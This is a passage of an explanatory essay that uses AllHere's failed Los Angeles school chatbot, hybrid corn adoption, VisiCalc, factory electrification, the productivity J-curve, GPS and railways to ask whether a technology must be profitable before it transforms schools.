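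AllHere, the startup behind the Los Angeles school district's chatbot Ed, shows how a small company can get into trouble with a very large customer. It started with a text-message service meant to reduce pupils' absences. In 2023 it won a contract worth up to $6 million to build Ed, a far more ambitious product than any it had made before. Ed was supposed to guide every pupil in the district and answer parents' questions.

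Ed launched in March 2024. By June, AllHere had run short of money and furloughed most of its staff. The district, which had paid the company about $3 million, soon switched the chatbot off, and AllHere then went into bankruptcy. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with fraud. According to the indictment, she had told investors that AllHere took in about $3.7 million in 2020, when the true figure was about $11,000.

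AllHere is unusual because of the alleged fraud, and most school startups that fail do so honestly. But the $11,000 it earned shows how little a new company may make from schools, even in a year when the pandemic had made them desperate for software.

### Do AI companies need schools' money?

Many schools pay nothing yet for a general chatbot, though districts do pay for specialised tutors and custom systems such as Ed.

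Even if every school paid, the revenue would matter little to the largest AI companies. If OpenAI could charge $20 a year for each of the roughly 50 million pupils in American public schools, it would bring in $1 billion. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, so even this unlikely outcome would add only 2%. Schools provided about 20% of Apple's sales in 1982.

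AI companies therefore fit Noble's thesis better than Control Data or Jostens did. They built their chatbots for everyone, and they stand to gain mostly future customers and a respectable reputation from schools. That makes it easier for them to give the product away, but also to lose interest in schools.

OpenAI is also losing a lot of money. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On those figures, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Fortune reported that its annualized revenue had hardly changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Investors have become nervous about the whole industry. When technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, Reuters listed doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending among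 the causes.

Google and Microsoft can afford to support a free chatbot for years because they make large profits from other products. But a free chatbot costs any company more as pupils use it more, since every question takes computing power. Apple, by contrast, had little more to pay for a donated computer once it had delivered the machine and trained a teacher.

### What happens when the free year ends?

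Control Data's free terminals are the clearest warning for schools that use free AI. Schools had a year to plan lessons around PLATO before they found out they couldn't afford to keep it. If Google started charging Miami-Dade $20 a year for each of the more than 100,000 pupils who have Gemini, the district would have to find more than $2 million a year or take the chatbot away.

Schools have more alternatives today. Jostens's software ran only on its own system, so a school that gave up the system lost the software too. A teacher can now use much the same lesson plan with Gemini, Copilot or ChatGPT, so competition should limit how much any one company can charge. Switching still takes work, because a careful district would have to repeat the testing and teacher training that Miami-Dade did for Gemini.

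A company could also keep its chatbot free but make it worse, for example by limiting how many questions a pupil can ask. Or it could drop the product, as IBM dropped the PCjr. A district can't prevent either, but it can agree on the second year's price before the free year starts and avoid building any course around a feature that only one company offers.

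## Must a technology be profitable before it transforms anything?

A chatbot could change schools even while the company that makes it is losing money, though the company may stop supplying it. Many people think a technology becomes transformative only after it becomes profitable. If they are right, AI companies' losses are a reason to expect little change in schools for now.

The claim that a technology must be profitable before it transforms anything is too vague to test unless it specifies whose profit counts. The maker's profit is what it earns from sales, as Apple did when it sold computers to schools. The adopter's profit is what the buyer gains from using the technology, beyond its cost. A company can earn a lot from software that does nothing for its customers, or go bankrupt selling a product they value highly. In this section, a technology is "transformative" if people use it to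 organise an activity differently and achieve something different as a result. Putting a computer in every classroom is not enough to meet that definition.

The claim that a technology transforms anything "only after" it becomes profitable makes profit a necessary condition. People can easily start treating profit as sufficient too, and take a booming industry as proof that change is coming. There are four possible claims: profit is necessary for transformation, sufficient for it, both, or neither.

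| | Profit is necessary | Profit is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's profit | Nothing changes until sellers make money | Once sellers make money, change follows |
| Adopter's profit | Nothing changes until users gain more than they spend | Once users gain more than they spend, change follows |

### Farmers and hybrid corn

The best evidence that profit matters comes from American farms. Hybrid corn, a cross between specially inbred lines, yielded about 15 to 20% more per acre than ordinary corn. Iowa farmers planted it on 6% of their corn land in 1935 and on 90% in 1940. Farmers in Alabama had hardly started planting it by 1945.

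The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to know why. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same S-shaped curve, called the logistic, to the figures for 31 states:

P = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

- P is the share of corn land planted with hybrids.
- t is the year, counted from 1940.
- K is the ceiling, the share at which planting levels off.
- b is the speed at which farmers switch.
- a moves the whole curve earlier or later.
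- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The share grows slowly at first, fastest when it is halfway to the ceiling, and slowly again near the end. If b is 1, it rises from 12% of the ceiling to 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% over four years. If b is 0.5, the same rise takes eight years. The table shows Griliches's results for four states, with the number of years each speed implies.

| State | Year it reached 10% of its ceiling | Speed (b) | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling (K) |
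|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

Griliches linked the starting dates to seed companies' profits. A hybrid bred for Iowa would often fail in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new seed for each region. Seed companies went first to places where farmers grew a lot of corn in a small area. Alabama's farmers were late mainly because nobody had good seed to sell them. But profit did not decide everything. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) notes that publicly funded research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin did far more breeding than the size of the local crop would suggest, which helped hybrids spread north faster than south.

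Differences in farmers' profit explained much of the difference in how quickly they adopted hybrid corn. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so farmers with good land and a lot of corn gained most. A 20% increase gives 600 extra bushels to a farmer with 60 acres that yield 50 bushels each, but only 45 to a farmer with 15 acres that yield 15 each. Yield and corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in adoption speed between states. An index of living standards had no clear additional effect, though Griliches admitted that the effects of poor land and poor people were hard to separate.

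A large gain is also easier to notice. Almost no farmer planted hybrids on all of his corn land the first time, and most tried them on only a small part. An extra 10 bushels an acre would soon stand out there, but one extra bushel might go unnoticed for years because yields also vary with the weather.

Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes this account of the early years. In Iowa's official trials, volunteer farmers grew hybrids and ordinary corn in adjacent fields, and the hybrids yielded more in nearly all of 166 comparisons. Sutch argues that despite the larger crops, hybrids had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936. He gives more credit for their early spread to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had money in it. The droughts of 1934 and 1936 followed,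 and one experimental hybrid withstood them very well.

Both accounts could be right if farmers acted on the profit they expected. Government publicity and a drought could have persuaded the first farmers in Iowa to switch, but they would not explain why Alabama's farmers, who got good seed a decade later, still took twice as long. Griliches was not entirely happy with a curve in which adoption depended only on time, and in an appendix to his thesis he had tried a model in which adoption depended directly on profit.

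Hybrid seed did not transform corn farming by itself either. American yields rose from about 25 bushels an acre before 1936 to 135 in 2000–02, but farmers also needed synthetic fertiliser and tractors to get the most from the seed. Sutch found similar rises in wheat, cotton and potatoes, and thinks cheap fertiliser explains them better.

### The same computer in an office and a school

VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released in 1979, gave businesses an equally clear reason to buy an Apple II. Users typed figures and formulas into a grid, and when they changed one figure, the program recalculated every figure that depended on it.

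Suppose an accountant who earned $15 an hour spent ten hours a week recalculating budgets by hand, and VisiCalc cut this to two hours. It would save $120 of the accountant's time a week, so a $3,000 computer system would pay for itself in 25 weeks. The accountant could also try 20 versions of a budget instead of one, which is a small transformation of the job.

Apple also made money selling the same computer to schools. But no teacher could calculate how many weeks a drill program would take to pay for itself, and most teaching stayed much as it was. Larry Cuban summarized the outcome as "Computer meets classroom; classroom wins" in Education Week in 1993.

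Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, who had sold the most to schools, had both hoped to transform them. Tes' *The revolution that wasn't* (2012) reports that at their last meeting, in May 2011, they agreed that computers had changed schools far less than they had changed media, medicine or law. Apple's long run of profitable school sales therefore shows that a maker's profit is not enough to transform schools.

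### Why factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity

VisiCalc could pay for itself within months because an accountant could use it without reorganising the office. Factories had to change much more before they got the main benefits of electricity.

In a factory that ran on steam, one engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how electricity replaced this system in stages:

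- **Line shaft drive:** from the 1880s, a factory replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. One large motor could drive more than 1,000 looms.
- **Group drive:** several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines.
- **Unit drive:** each machine had its own motor, so the factory needed no shafts at all.

Printers and clothing makers were among the first to buy electric motors because they wanted clean, steady power. They could benefit from electricity without changing how they worked. Edison's electric company also had good reason to expect large profits from motors, which would use its generators by day, when few people needed lights. But neither the adopters' early gains nor the company's prospect of profit transformed manufacturing.

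Unit drive let owners rearrange the factory because machines no longer had to line up along a shaft. Owners could put the machines in the order of the work, house them in a lighter single-storey building whose walls didn't have to support a shaft, and stop one section without stopping the rest.

The table compares the spread of electric motors with output per hour of work and per unit of capital (buildings, equipment and stock). The first two electric shares come from horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, and the last two from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). The changes in output come from Devine's figures.

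| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour, change over ten years | Output per unit of capital, change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | +72% | +52% |

Electric motors already supplied half of factory power in 1919, but output per hour had grown no faster than before. Over the next ten years, it rose by 72%.

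Paul David, an economic historian, and his colleague Gavin Wright argue that much of the delay in electrifying factories arose because owners would have lost money by knocking down steam-era factories that still worked. The price of electricity fell after about 1914, and in the 1920s many companies were investing in new plants anyway, so they could design them around unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor.

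Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a stronger reason to get more out of each worker. But David and Wright found that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) also found that, between 1905 and 1926, North Carolina manufacturers that electrified increased their productivity and output compared with those that did not. Their workers earned more on average, but labour's share of income fell, so the profits did not benefit everyone equally.

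### Losses first, profits later

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, because many industries can use it and it prompts further inventions in each. It also requires new buildings, training and methods, which economists call complementary investment. Much of this investment never appears in a company's accounts, which can make a useful technology look like a failure for years.

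The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that one could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers an explanation. While employees are learning and reorganising, they produce less to sell, so measured productivity falls. Later the new methods increase output, and productivity seems to jump. On a graph, the fall and rise look roughly like a J.

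Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make 10 units a year. It buys new software, and for two years 20 of the workers rewrite procedures and train the others. After that, all 100 work in production and each make 12 units a year. The table leaves out the price of the software.

| Year | Workers making goods | Units made | Units per employee | Running total compared with the old method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
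| Before | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 800 | 8 | −200 |
| 2 | 80 | 800 | 8 | −400 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,200 | 12 | −200 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,200 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,200 | 12 | +200 |

After two years, an accountant would see a 20% fall in productivity and no return, because the accounts leave out the valuable new way of working that the 20 workers were building. In year 3, the accountant would make the opposite mistake and credit the whole improvement to the people and machines that are in the accounts.

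These hidden investments can be very large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research in which each $1 of computers was associated with as much as $11.80 of a company's stock market value. The true figure could be anywhere from about $4 to $20, and the estimate may be too high if well-run companies also buy more computers. Still, most of that value must lie in things other than the computers. In their 2021 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculate that counting such investments in computing would put American productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

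Schools got much less help of this kind. In the 1980s, companies gave Californian schools mostly hardware, with little for training or support.

AI seems to follow a similar curve in industry. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Those that adopted AI became less productive at first, and the loss was not just an accounting error. Unfinished goods piled up, and the companies bought robots and cut jobs. Early adopters that got through the losses later grew faster on average, but an average that covers only the survivors makes adoption look safer than it was.

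According to the Census Bureau's summary of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, AI also reduced profitability in the short run. These manufacturers changed how they worked while AI was costing them money, before they made any profit from it. This is evidence against the view that profit must come first, though the manufacturers may have needed to expect a profit.

Sellers can also use the J-curve to excuse a disappointing product by saying that the customer is still in the dip. The theory explains why a good technology may look bad at first, but a bad technology looks the same at that stage. Peru's schools had laptops for ten years without any rise in test results, which is a long time for an initial dip to last.

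### Makers that never made a profit

A technology can be transformative before its makers profit from it. Several important technologies were, while their makers were losing money or not trying to make any.

The US Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which connected its first sites in 1969. Government rules kept most commercial traffic off the main academic network until the early 1990s. By then, email had changed how many scientists worked together. This change began without profit, though profit later helped the internet spread as private companies brought it to most homes.

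GPS is an even clearer example. The American government built it for the armed forces and lets anyone receive its signals for free. It has changed how people navigate, deliver parcels and survey land, although the government has never made a profit from it.

The claim that a technology must be profitable before it transforms anything is almost impossible to refute if anybody's profit counts, because somebody makes money from nearly every widely used technology. GPS, for example, would count as profitable because companies make money from receivers and map apps.

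British investors put large sums into railways in the 1840s, but railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. Some lines paid dividends, but many shareholders never recovered their money. Over the same years, the network roughly tripled in length and made it much cheaper and faster to move goods and people. Investors needed the hope of a profit to build the railways, but passengers benefited whether or not the lines made one.

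OpenAI is in a similar position. In October 2026, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central problems, the restriction and Kakeya conjectures, in every dimension. OpenAI published it that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, just after a quarter in which its operating loss exceeded its revenue. AI has already changed what mathematics can achieve, even if universities take longer to adapt how mathematicians work.

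A new technology needs somebody willing to pay for it, but its maker doesn't have to be profitable. Investors are covering OpenAI's losses because they expect profits later, much as railway investors did. Taxpayers paid for GPS without expecting a profit.

| | The activity changed a great deal | The activity changed little |
|---|---|---|
| The maker profited | Spreadsheets on the Apple II in offices | The Apple II in schools |
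| The maker lost money or did not seek a profit | GPS, AI in mathematics | PLATO in schools |

Some profitable technologies changed things and others didn't, and the same is true of unprofitable ones, so the maker's profit is a poor guide to whether anything changed. The adopter's gain is a better guide. An accountant could see within weeks that VisiCalc saved time. OpenAI had a computer-checked version of its proof the day after the models found it, so mathematicians did not have to take the company's word that it was correct.

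### What does a school gain?

If a better mathematics program raises scores at a public school, the school's budget usually stays the same. The benefit goes to the pupils, their future employers and the public. The people who choose the technology must therefore have reasons other than revenue for wanting it.

#### Test results

Higher test scores can win a school praise or protect it from penalties, so they are the closest thing it has to a profit from learning. But it is much harder for a teacher to tell whether a program has raised scores than it was for a farmer to compare two adjacent fields. Chance alone can produce a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations (SD), in either direction, between this year's class of 25 and last year's. Good mathematics software has typically raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 SD, which is much too small to notice in one class.

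Schools also benefit only from what the tests measure, and they get little credit on grade-level tests for helping a child who is years behind catch up partway.

#### Saved time

Teachers can see straight away whether a chatbot saves them time. Suppose it saves a teacher two hours a week for 36 weeks, and each hour is worth $40. The time saved would be worth $2,880 a year, or 12 times the cost of a $240 subscription. This probably explains why teachers took up AI so quickly.

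The district still pays the same salaries, so it can't recover the $240 from lower costs as a factory owner could, unless it employs fewer teachers. According to Education Week's *Classroom Technology* (1999), cutting costs and reducing the need for teachers were among the reasons for bringing earlier technologies into schools. Most of those technologies became marginal after about ten years.

Saving teachers time doesn't necessarily help pupils. A teacher might use two spare hours to talk to struggling children, but might also have saved those hours by accepting a worse lesson plan. When teachers in the Turkish trial got a chatbot, their pupils' average scores did not rise.

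#### What parents want

Parents can put pressure on a school board, and where families choose between schools, a popular school attracts more pupils and the funding that comes with them. That funding is fairly close to ordinary revenue. But parents mostly judge what they can see, and a new computer room is easier to see than a slightly better understanding of fractions. Their demand can make a technology spread, as it did in the 1980s, or stop it, as it has in some districts in 2026, but it doesn't show whether pupils are learning.

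#### Political credit

A politician gets credit for a technology when it arrives. The French government that rushed computers into schools before an election had little time to find out whether children learned more. A politician can also get credit for a moratorium as soon as it begins.

This timing fits badly with the J-curve. A company's owners bear the early losses but can also keep the later profits. A minister or superintendent who funds years of training and accepts the disruption will often have left before the benefits appear. Announcing a purchase is safer, which may be one reason school systems have spent so much on machines and so little on learning to use them.

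### Can a school rebuild itself like a factory?

A school that wanted to copy the factories of the 1920s would have to reorganise around the new technology. The Christensen Institute's *AI in classrooms* discusses the idea that an AI tutor added to the existing system would be only a "point solution", a tool that improves one step and leaves the rest unchanged. A fast learner who finished the year's mathematics in March would have to stop, or carry on with little help, because teachers often train to teach one level. The problem would get worse in later grades as the gap between fast and slow learners widened.

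This is much like putting an electric motor on an old line shaft. To get more from the tutor, a school might have to stop grouping children by age, retrain its teachers and change its examinations. But factory owners could copy a design that was visibly making money, such as Henry Ford's, which he openly explained to other manufacturers. No school system has yet produced equally convincing results by reorganising around AI. A school that reorganised now would certainly face disruption, for a benefit that nobody has measured.

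### Which version of the claim survives?

A technology's profit for its maker is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to transform a field. GPS changed navigation without earning its maker a profit, while most teaching stayed the same even though Apple earned a good profit from schools.

The adopter's profit predicts adoption better, if it includes gains that aren't money and gains that people only expect. Griliches could predict fairly well how fast farmers would switch to hybrid corn by looking at how much they stood to gain. Accountants bought computers and teachers took up chatbots because they also expected to gain something. A government can buy a technology for people who see no use for it, as Los Angeles did with the lessons on its iPads, but it can't easily make them use it.

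People rarely adopt a technology willingly and keep using it unless they expect to gain from it, but an expected gain isn't enough to bring about a transformation. Printers gained from electric motors in the 1890s without changing how they worked, and manufacturing as a whole changed only when rebuilding factories also became profitable.

Schools have a difficulty that farms did not, because the person who profits from a technology may not be the person it is meant to benefit. Even when they are the same person, the gain may not be the intended one. A pupil who asks a chatbot for the answers saves an hour that evening. That gain is large and obvious, and the product is free, which explains why chatbots spread among pupils faster than any school could have arranged. But the pupils in the Turkish high school who practised with an ordinary chatbot also made their work easier, and they did worse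 in the exam as a result.
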